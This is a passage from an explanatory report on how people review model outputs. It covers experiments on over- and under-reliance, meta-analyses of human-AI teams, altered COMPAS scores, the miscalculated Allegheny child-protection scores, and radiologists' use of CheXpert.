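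These results are encouraging, but people offered a reward for finding bias also learn that there is bias to find, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of the money from the effect of that hint. Bias may also be easier to correct than isolated mistakes, because it follows a pattern. A reviewer who learns that a model scores one group too low knows which way to move those scores. The students in Zurich also had money at stake, but they couldn't tell from a profile whether a recommendation of 72 was too high or too low.

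## Predicting students' results: when people adjust too much

In two sets of American experiments, people also predicted students' results with help from a model. In the first, they caught more of the model's mistakes when they had longer to think. In the second, they forecast best when they could change the model's figures only slightly or not at all. These results are compatible because the first set tested predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, while the second tested a model's ordinary forecasts.

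### More time to catch reversed predictions

For the first experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with a model's prediction. To get people to trust the model, the researchers described it as 85% accurate and picked 15 practice cases on which this was true. On new students it was only 66.5% accurate.

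The test covered 36 students. Participants saw 15 wrong predictions, seven that the model had got wrong on its own and eight correct ones that the researchers had reversed. The students were split into four blocks of nine, shown in random order, and participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block.

People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Each block contained only two reversed predictions, so each percentage comes from 94 answers. The estimated effect was about one percentage point per extra second, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 1.8, which includes effects too small to matter.

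People rejected only about 10% of the predictions that hadn't been reversed, whatever the time limit. Extra time therefore seems to have made them better at spotting the reversed predictions without making them more sceptical in general. But a quarter of the unreversed predictions were also wrong, so even if people never rejected a correct one, they caught at most about 40% of the model's own mistakes.

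In the experiments on river lengths, extra time had no such benefit. The difference may be because a pass-or-fail prediction can't be partly corrected. People with more time may have read more of the ten facts and found one that contradicted the model. As Collins points out, the experiment can't distinguish people who start from the model's answer and adjust from people who accept it unless they see a clear reason not to.

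### Spending the time on doubtful cases

People's time is limited, so the second experiment tested whether they could spend more of it on the predictions most likely to be wrong. The model now used only seven of the ten facts, so the 479 participants had some information that the model didn't use. Its predictions were correct for 60% of the 40 students. Half of the predictions were high-confidence, and 70% of those were correct. The low-confidence half must have been correct 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

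| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on the model's low-confidence errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| With model, equal time | about 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| With model, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| With model, longer when its confidence was low | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same, and told the model's confidence | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

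Seeing a wrong prediction made people less accurate. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, people given 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time without its prediction but only 37.5% of the time with it. Extra time alone barely helped. Extra time with a label showing that the model's confidence was low helped more, but no group got the label without the extra time, so most of the improvement may have come from the label.

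When nobody explained the extra time, it may even have made people less willing to accept the model's high-confidence predictions. They accepted 84% of them, compared with about 88% in the groups with equal or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longest on the model's worst predictions made the model look less reliable than it was.

### Letting people change a forecast slightly

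A reviewer can also do harm by refusing to use a good model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model more readily if they could alter its forecasts. As in the Zurich experiment, people predicted high school students' percentiles on a maths test. They knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In the first experiment, 288 people each made 20 forecasts. Three of the four groups had to choose beforehand between the model's forecasts and their own:

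| Group | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change by people using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't change | None | 32% | None |
| Adjust by 10 | All 20, by up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| Change 10 | Any 10 of the 20, by any amount | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| Use freely | All 20, by any amount | No choice; everyone saw it | 8.2 percentiles |

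People were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 71% when they could change each forecast by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was 2. Most did not adjust as much as they were allowed to. The average change was 5.0 percentiles with a limit of 10, 2.6 with a limit of 5, and 1.3 with a limit of 2.

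The groups that could change the model's forecasts were more accurate than the group that could not, but mainly because more of their members used the model. The changes themselves may not have helped. Using data from the first experiment, Collins compared the forecasts of people who chose the model with the model's unaltered forecasts. When people could change forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, their changes barely affected accuracy. When they could change ten forecasts by any amount, their changes made the forecasts worse.

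An earlier version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports a similar result from another task, in which 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The option to change ten forecasts freely raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but people given this option made forecasts no more accurate than those of people who could not change the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants frequently made the model's forecasts worse, but argue that this may be worth accepting to get people to use the model.

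Large changes are riskier because the damage from an uninformed change grows with the square of its size. Suppose a model's typical error is 20 percentiles and a reviewer's changes are unrelated to the truth. Changing every forecast by 5 percentiles raises the typical error to √(400 + 25), or 20.6. Changing half of the forecasts by 12 percentiles raises it to √(400 + 72), or 21.7. The average change is only slightly larger in the second case (6 percentiles instead of 5), but the error rises by almost three times as much.

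The third experiment tested what happened after people had seen the model make mistakes. The 818 participants made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, Dietvorst and colleagues found an average error of 17.9 percentiles among people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 18.2 among those who left them alone, 20.3 among those who used the model freely, and 24.5 among those who relied on their own forecasts. More careful people may have chosen the better methods, but the unaltered model also did better than free use in the first round, when the researchers assigned methods at random.

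Being able to change the model's forecasts also made people more willing to use them unaltered later. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose the unaltered forecasts, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use them.

These limits would be dangerous if the model made an extreme error. A reviewer who can move a forecast by only 10 percentiles can correct at most a quarter of a 40-percentile error, and one who can move it by only 2 can correct at most a twentieth. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest allowing unlimited changes to a few forecasts where people have important information that the algorithm lacks, as company planners sometimes do. Their participants saw only the facts that the model used, so the experiments could not show the benefits of such a rule.

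### Is following the model a bias?

Rastogi and colleagues argue that people accepted the model's wrong predictions because of anchoring bias. Collins objects that trusting the model was reasonable, because the researchers had described it as 85% accurate and the practice cases supported this. On the cases the model got wrong, participants could have done as well as people working alone only by ignoring it completely. They would then have lost its help on the cases it got right.

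A short calculation supports this objection. Suppose a person who is right 62% of the time disagrees with a model that is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the model is:

(0.85 × 0.38) / (0.85 × 0.38 + 0.15 × 0.62) = 0.78

The person should therefore accept the model's prediction, even though this will sometimes mean giving up a correct answer.

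Collins also noticed that across the groups in the second experiment, people who followed fewer wrong predictions also followed fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. For example, a warning might lead people to reject 50% of wrong outputs instead of 40%, but to accept only 85% of right outputs instead of 90%. This would raise final accuracy from 70% to 71% if the model is right 60% of the time, but lower it from 82.5% to about 80% if the model is right 85% of the time. Collins suspects that if the model had really been 85% accurate, the main problem would have been people following it too little.

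But trusting a model can be reasonable on average and still fail on errors that people can recognise. The model's 85% accuracy is an average across all students. Suppose it predicts a pass for a student with many absences and several past failures, while the person expects a fail and would be right about 95% of students like this. By the same formula, the model then has only a 23% chance of being right, so the person should overrule it. Someone who accepts the prediction because the model is usually right has ignored the best evidence available, whether or not anchoring is the cause.

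Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate how many outputs people accept from how well they choose which ones to accept. In their example, an AI system gets seven out of ten yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer accepts seven of its recommendations and reverses the other three. The reviewer could end up with between four and ten correct decisions, depending on which three they reverse. Accepting seven at random would average 5.8 correct decisions, compared with seven for accepting all ten. The trade-off that Collins describes arises when reviewers change how many outputs they accept without getting better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

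Evidence that people can get better at this is mixed. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, extra time helped people reject reversed predictions without making them reject more of the others. Collins doubts this result. The researchers did not preregister the experiment or publish their data, and Collins suspects an error in the chart because a 10% rejection rate seems unbelievably low. That rate is low but possible, since people in the second experiment rejected only 12% to 16% of high-confidence predictions.

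In the second experiment, people who saw the confidence label were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate on low-confidence errors than the other groups with a model. These errors made up ten of the 40 cases, so the improvement alone would have raised overall accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points. The actual lead was only 0.4 to 0.9 points, so they lost roughly half of the gain by doing worse on other students. Collins's trade-off was therefore only partial, although the overall lead was small enough to be due to chance.

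The label also gave people a reason to follow their own judgment when the model's confidence was low, since those predictions were no better than a coin toss and a person working alone was right 62% of the time. Yet in cases where the model was wrong with low confidence, people who saw the label were right only 43.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people working alone. They may not have realised that "low" meant 50%. When the model was wrong with high confidence, people working alone were right only 30% of the time. Most people would have made the same mistakes as the model, so being more sceptical of it would have helped little.

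Later work with language models has found much the same trade-off. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on logic questions from the American law school admission test and on the number of beans in a jar. Half of the logic advice was wrong. Highlighting uncertain words, or giving the reasoning without the final answer, made people reject more of the wrong advice on the logic questions, but they also seemed to reject more of the right advice. A plain reminder to verify the information led people to reject more of the wrong advice and accept more of the right advice. This result is encouraging, but it comes from two logic questions, and the reminder did not have the same benefit with the beans.

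Reviewers may also choose better if checking takes less effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations have often failed to reduce overreliance because checking them was about as much work as doing the task. When an explanation is much easier to check, people should have more reason to look for errors before accepting the AI's answer.

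### When people and AI do worse together

Collins's broader claim that people usually follow AI too little draws on a *meta-analysis*, a study that pools the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations.

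| Comparison | Average difference in performance |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, where AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| Same, where people alone were better | +0.46 |

AI usually helped people, but on average organisations would have done better using only the more accurate of the two. The main exception was when people were already more accurate than the AI. In one set of experiments, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. In classifying images of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its help.

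When people can only accept or reject an AI's answer, their final accuracy equals the AI's accuracy plus the share of answers they correct, minus the share they change from right to wrong. In every 100 answers, people must have changed at least four from right to wrong on the hotel reviews, and corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

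This supports Collins where the AI is stronger than the person, because people do worse than the AI only if their changes do more harm than good. It does not show that people should accept every output. Those who spoiled correct hotel answers probably also missed some of the AI's errors, and the averages don't show how they would have handled an extreme one. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular workplace.

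The type of task mattered too. People and AI together performed 0.27 below the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options, but 0.19 above it when creating something, such as text or images. The 0.19 figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

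More capable AI has not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier study. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when the most unusual experiments were excluded. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some errors may remain in the data.

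One way to avoid spoiling good outputs is to stop asking people to review all of them. Only three of the 106 experiments in the first meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In the newer meta-analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. These experiments may also have differed in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as an idea to test.

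## Wrong risk scores in criminal justice and child protection

Courts use statistical models to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and child-protection agencies use them to help decide which families to investigate. A wrong score can help keep someone in jail or leave a child in danger, so an official usually makes the final decision. Researchers can't ethically give judges or social workers false scores about real people, so they have mostly tested members of the public. But a software fault in Pennsylvania gave child-protection workers thousands of wrong scores.

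### Altered reoffending scores

COMPAS, a commercial program that many American courts use, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In one online experiment, participants read short profiles of 40 people arrested in Florida. Each profile gave the person's age, sex, race, charge and criminal record, along with a COMPAS score that the researchers had altered. They lowered the scores by three points for one group of participants and raised them by three points for another, within limits of 0 and 10. Participants then scored each defendant's risk themselves.

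Both groups rated the same defendants, but the average rating was 3.9 in the first group and 6.0 in the second. The two versions of a score were at most six points apart, so people's ratings shifted by at least a third of the difference. The researchers' measure of anchoring, averaged over the 40 defendants, gives a share of 57%. If that is right, people removed about 43% of the alteration. The most successful group in the apartment experiments removed a similar share of the error in the price of the three-bathroom flat.

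The participants had little to check the scores against. In an earlier experiment with 225 people and unaltered scores, COMPAS correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend 65% of the time. People who saw only the profiles were right 54% of the time, and those who also saw the scores were right 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. A written warning about the program's possible racial bias made no significant difference.

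Lin, Jung and colleagues found in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) that people's unaided predictions are even worse when reoffending is rare. In one set of cases, police rearrested only 11% of defendants for a violent crime. COMPAS was right about 89% of all defendants in the set, no better than predicting that nobody would be rearrested. Participants who got no feedback were right about only 60%, because they overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them how rare rearrest was. Someone who predicts this poorly has good reason to rely on a score and little chance of noticing that it is three points off.

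### Judging whether a score is accurate

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether people could tell how accurate a risk model was. In the study, 1,156 people estimated the chance that defendants would miss their trial or get arrested before it. Another 732 estimated the chance that borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Each person judged 40 cases, giving a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

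The researchers subtracted the squared error of each prediction from 1. A perfect prediction therefore scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75.

| Condition | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Saw the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judged first, then saw the prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Saw the prediction, and learned the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
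| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The group that saw explanations and the group that had the model's answer already filled in also did worse than the model alone. For defendants, a person who ignored the profiles and always answered 30% would have scored about 0.78, as good as the best group, because about 32% of the defendants in the sample missed trial or were arrested.

At the end, participants rated how confident they were in their own decisions and how accurate the model was. More confident people were not more accurate in any condition, and in two they were less accurate. People's ratings of the model did not rise with its accuracy on the cases they had seen. They also didn't give its predictions more weight when these were closer to the truth, except in one of the ten comparisons, for loans with explanations.

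This was a very hard test because most participants never learned any outcomes. They also all used the same model, so its accuracy varied between them mainly because they saw different cases. As with the test scores in the Zurich experiment, a prediction that turned out badly may still have been the best anyone could make. The results therefore show that people can't sense a model's accuracy just by using it, but not that they would miss a glaring error. Officials who rarely learn how their cases turned out are in much the same position as the participants. Green has since criticised laws that rely on human oversight.

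Learning the outcomes did not help people who were predicting defendants' behaviour. They gave the same answer as the model 43% of the time before seeing the first outcome, and 26% of the time on average afterwards. Many switched to answers of 0% or 100%. True answers had made people more accurate in the dot-counting experiment, where a true count shows how far off an estimate was. A single arrest, however, is very weak evidence of whether 30% was a sensible estimate.

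The model's influence also depended on the defendant's race. When it predicted a higher risk than people working alone did, participants who saw its prediction from the start gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. This gap of 0.38 shrank to 0.07 among participants who made their own judgment before seeing the prediction.

### Judging a case before seeing the AI's view

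People who made their own prediction before seeing the model's were the most accurate in both of Green and Chen's tasks, but only partly because they revised their answers. Their first predictions about defendants already scored 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw the model, apparently because they had learned from its predictions on earlier cases. Seeing the model's prediction for the current defendant added only 0.010. As with the apartment prices, people who learn from a model this way may also learn its mistakes.

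Revising also made some good answers worse. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed the predictions about defendants. In 36% of cases, the person's first answer was more accurate than the model's, and seeing the model's prediction made the final answer worse in about a third of those cases.

Noti and Chen therefore trained a second model to show the risk estimate only when it was likely to improve on the person's first answer. In an experiment with 1,096 people, participants scored an average of 0.781 with this method, compared with 0.770 when they always saw the estimate after judging. But they failed to identify 51% of the defendants who went on to break their release terms, compared with 42% when they always saw the estimate.

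People gave the estimate a weight of 0.81 when it appeared selectively, 0.77 when it appeared in randomly chosen cases, and 0.32 when it always appeared. Showing advice less often may therefore make people follow it more, whether or not it is good. That would be dangerous if the risk model developed a fault that the second model could not detect.

The evidence in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gave people a much better chance of noticing a mistake. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

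One group saw the AI's view, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other group did this in reverse. In the third case, 66% of people who had not yet seen the AI's view judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. But this advantage mostly disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the AI's view and had to confirm or change it:

| Response to the AI's wrong view | Saw the AI's view first | Judged first |
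|---|---|---|
| Changed it to the right answer | 26 people (34%) | 32 people (43%) |
| Changed it to "medium" | 35 people (46%) | 32 people (43%) |
| Kept it | 15 people (20%) | 10 people (14%) |

The difference between 34% and 43% could be due to chance. Few people in either group fully accepted the AI's wrong assessment. Many chose "medium", a compromise between that assessment and the evidence, which is under-adjustment on a three-point scale. At least 17 of the 49 people who were right at first changed their answer.

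In a second experiment, 260 participants judged the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When witness statements suggested innocence but the AI indicated guilt, people who had seen the AI's assessment gave an average of 28, compared with 18 for those who had not. When the statements suggested guilt but the AI indicated innocence, the averages were 71 and 80. If the AI's "high" counts as 100 and its "low" as 0, people removed nearly 90% of its error, far more than the 43% for altered COMPAS scores. This is probably because clear witness statements are much stronger evidence than a defendant's age and record. Even so, only about 30% of each group corrected all three of the AI's mistakes.

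A first judgment therefore has limited value if people can abandon it as soon as they see the output. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide and the AI should offer a second opinion, with someone else settling any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement.

### How judges and officials use scores

Professionals may treat scores differently from members of the public. Judges interviewed for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) said that when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, they paid more attention to details of the defendant than to risk assessment scores. One judge, however, described deferring to the recommendation when the score was very high or very low, and going back to the individual risk factors when it was in the middle. This saves time if extreme scores are reliable, but the most extreme errors would get the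 least scrutiny.

What people say in interviews may also differ from what they do. Agudo and colleagues cite figures for RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, and only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. But the 3.2% covers all ratings, including those that weren't high, and officials may have been right to accept most of those. To find out how well officials correct mistakes, researchers would need to know which ratings were wrong.

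### The Allegheny County hotline

Researchers had this information for a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. Call workers decide whether to investigate many of the others. In August 2016, the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20.

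According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the tool at the time used one model to estimate the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home and another to estimate the chance of a further report about the child. Each model's estimates were divided into 20 bands, and the worker saw the highest score from either model for any child in the call. If a call concerned two children, with removal scores of 12 and 17 and further-report scores of 15 and 9, the worker would see 17.

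If any child had a removal score of 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation. A worker could still reject the call, but only with a supervisor's approval. A high further-report score alone did not trigger this rule. Workers saw the final score but not the information behind it or any explanation.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating scores because some of its queries for a family's records wrongly returned zero. A parent with several earlier child-protection reports could therefore appear to have none. The county has since fixed the fault.

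De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers had seen. A later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), gives more detailed counts. Of 10,946 calls, 53% had a score that was too low, 24% had one that was too high and only 22% had the right one. Most of the errors were small, with about 10% of calls off by more than five points. But even a small error near the threshold could keep a call from being marked as mandatory, and 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have been marked (69%) were not.

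### What the workers corrected

The first analysis shows how often workers investigated different kinds of call:

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, which was right or too high | about 30% |
| Should have been marked mandatory, before the tool | 58% |
| Should have been marked mandatory, after the tool | 71% |
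| Marked mandatory | 66% |
| Marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |

When the shown score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated calls about twice as often if the real score was higher. If they had followed the shown scores alone, the rates would have been the same. More than half of the investigations of calls with higher real scores led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% for other calls in this range.

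Workers also investigated a steady share of the calls that should have been marked as mandatory, whatever score they saw. This held even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low. On average, the wrong scores did not make workers less likely to investigate, so by this measure they corrected the whole error. They did much better than participants in the experiments with altered COMPAS scores.

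Fogliato and colleagues compared calls with the same recalculated score, adjusting for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the shown score had been too low as when it had been right. Workers did not necessarily overcorrect, though, because investigated calls with scores that had been too low were also much more likely to lead to services or a reopened case. These families were probably at higher risk than even the recalculated score indicated.

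Workers did less to correct scores that were too high. At most displayed scores, they investigated overscored calls about as often as calls with correct scores. They became more sceptical only in the highest range, and the evidence for that is thin. The drop from 66% to 57% for calls wrongly marked as mandatory looks like partial correction, but Fogliato and colleagues count only 41 such calls, so the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

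The later analysis also offers weak evidence that the mandatory label led workers to investigate too often. Calls given the label by mistake were investigated more often than similar calls, and those investigations led to services less often. Neither difference met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. If the effect is real, needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged workers from rejecting calls they doubted.

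Workers may have corrected low scores better than high ones because errors in low scores were easier to spot. A worker could find an alarming fact in the family's history that the tool had ignored, whereas recognizing that a score was too high meant noticing that nothing in the records justified it. Workers may also have feared missing an abused child more than ordering an unnecessary investigation. The studies did not test either explanation.

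According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in Maryland where officials had miscalculated the sentences recommended by state guidelines. They found that, for violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, were better at resisting errors that would have led to no action.

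### Why the workers did so well

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records was a key reason. Workers could look up a family's history themselves and find the correct information even when the tool's queries returned zero. They also had information from the call, which the tool didn't use. By contrast, participants in the COMPAS experiments had only a short profile and could not look anything up.

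This kind of access helps most when the records are right but the model processes them incorrectly. If a clerk had entered an arrest under the wrong parent's name, the worker and the tool would both have had the same false record, and only the call might have revealed the mistake. Access is also of little use to a reviewer who has no time to look at the records. The county wanted a single score because its records contained hundreds of pieces of information.

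Experience probably helped too. Many of the workers had made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people hired later might not do as well.

The lack of explanations could have helped or hurt. A list of the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, because workers would have seen a zero where the records showed several reports. But they might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the records. Without explanations, workers corrected many individual calls, apparently without realising that the tool was broken. An organisation could look for such faults by checking whether reviewers keep overriding the same kind of output.

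The form of the decision may also have made correction easier for the hotline workers. They only had to decide whether to investigate, and the score was one of several things they considered. People in the COMPAS experiment had to give a number on the same scale as the score they saw, and anchoring is best established for that kind of answer. However, all of the hotline workers had access to the same records and calls and made the same type of decision, so the data can't show which of these mattered most.

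### Reasons for caution

The comparison is weak partly because the researchers did not choose which calls got wrong scores. The fault depended partly on the family's circumstances, and nobody has been able to reproduce it. Families with long histories had more information for the tool to lose, and their calls may also have sounded more serious. Workers could then have investigated these families because of what the caller said, without noticing that the score was wrong.

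The recalculated scores may also include information that wasn't available during the call, which could make workers look better at correcting errors than they were. For example, an investigation may have found that a different adult had harmed the child, and the updated record may have raised the recalculated score. The original score would then seem too low, and the worker would seem to have corrected it, even though the investigation caused the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores much less than the faulty queries did, but they could not rule them out.

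After the tool was introduced, workers investigated more of the highest-risk calls, even though most of these calls lacked the mandatory label. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that this happened because the scores were usually still fairly high, or because the tool had made workers pay more attention to a family's history. If the second explanation is right, the tool improved decisions even when its output was wrong.

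The outcome data are also incomplete because the researchers know whether a family received services only if a worker investigated the call. They can't tell how many children workers left at risk by rejecting calls with falsely low scores. Since most errors were mild, the data also provide little evidence about extreme ones. A separate problem gave newborn babies a score of 0 for the first four months, although the scale starts at 1. The analysis covers only calls for which the tool had estimated a score, so it doesn't show how workers responded to these obviously wrong scores.

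### What happened to the tool

The county still uses the tool. *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) describes an evaluation commissioned by the county, which found that the tool had changed which children workers investigated but had not increased the overall rate of investigations. According to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, the evaluation also found that decisions became more accurate for the children workers investigated, but possibly slightly less accurate for the others.

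Much of the later debate has been about race. In 2022 an Associated Press investigation raised concerns about the reliability of such tools and their effect on racial disparities. It also noted that Illinois had dropped a similar tool. The county disputed parts of the article, as did the Carnegie Mellon researchers whose work it described. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit, also criticised the tool in *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (HRDAG, 2023).

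The workers seem to have reduced the disparity that the tool would have produced on its own. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that if the county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring calls, it would have investigated 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others. The workers' actual rates were 62% and 53%, and this gap of nine percentage points was the same as before the county introduced the tool. More recent research, accepted by a journal in May 2026, found that the tool had reduced racial disparities both in decisions to investigate and in removals of children from their homes.

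The model has also changed and now estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The county's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services), says that staff use the score alongside their experience and clinical expertise. But the tool has been in place for ten years, and a growing share of the staff have presumably never screened calls without it.

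## Radiologists working with AI readings

Like the Allegheny call workers, radiologists can check an automated output against the original evidence, in their case the scan. They also have years of training. Yet in one large experiment, they made too little use of an AI system that was better than most of them, and in others they followed suggestions that researchers had deliberately made wrong.

### A good AI that did not help

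In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and give the probability that each condition was present. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 system that was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and also gives a probability for each condition.

The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray, so radiologists who saw the history had information that the AI did not.

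The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients under each of the four combinations. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings to let them forget the earlier ones. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two versions show how a radiologist's assessment of the same patient changes.

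Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the standard. A condition counted as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%.

The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history did bring their answers closer to that verdict, reducing the average error by 4%.

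Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's reading improved radiologists' assessments when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened them when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

The AI's lead depends partly on who sets the standard. When the researchers replaced the specialists' judgment with the average judgment of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. That standard may favour the participants, because they could share the same mistakes.

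Martin (2026, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*) reanalysed the data as yes-or-no answers on 15 findings. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Accuracy is a blunt measure here because 13 of the 15 findings were present in only about 4% of cases, so someone who always answered "absent" would have been right about 96% of the time on those 13.

### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

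Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It works with odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its strength, which is how many times more likely that evidence is when the condition is present than when it is absent. The researchers described the radiologists' answers with this equation:

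log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reviewer has b and d equal to 1 and counts only the evidence the AI adds to what they already know. To estimate how much the AI added, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's answers and the radiologists' unaided ones.

The best-fitting version of the equation had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. With a weight of 0.26, AI evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. Planners likewise gave good forecasts too little weight when they changed them too much.

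The second error was treating the AI's reading as independent of the radiologist's own. Suppose 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia, and the X-ray shows a cloudy patch that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The patch raises the odds of pneumonia from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. If the AI detects the same patch and also gives 50%, its reading adds no new evidence, and the best estimate is still 50%.

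| How the radiologist treats the AI's 50% | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that it rests on the same patch | 1 | 50% |
| Counts the patch again at full weight | 1 × 4 = 4 | 80% |
| Counts the patch again with a weight of 0.26 | 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 | 59% |

The two errors partly offset each other here, because giving the AI little weight reduces the error from counting the patch twice. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their readings worse, unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

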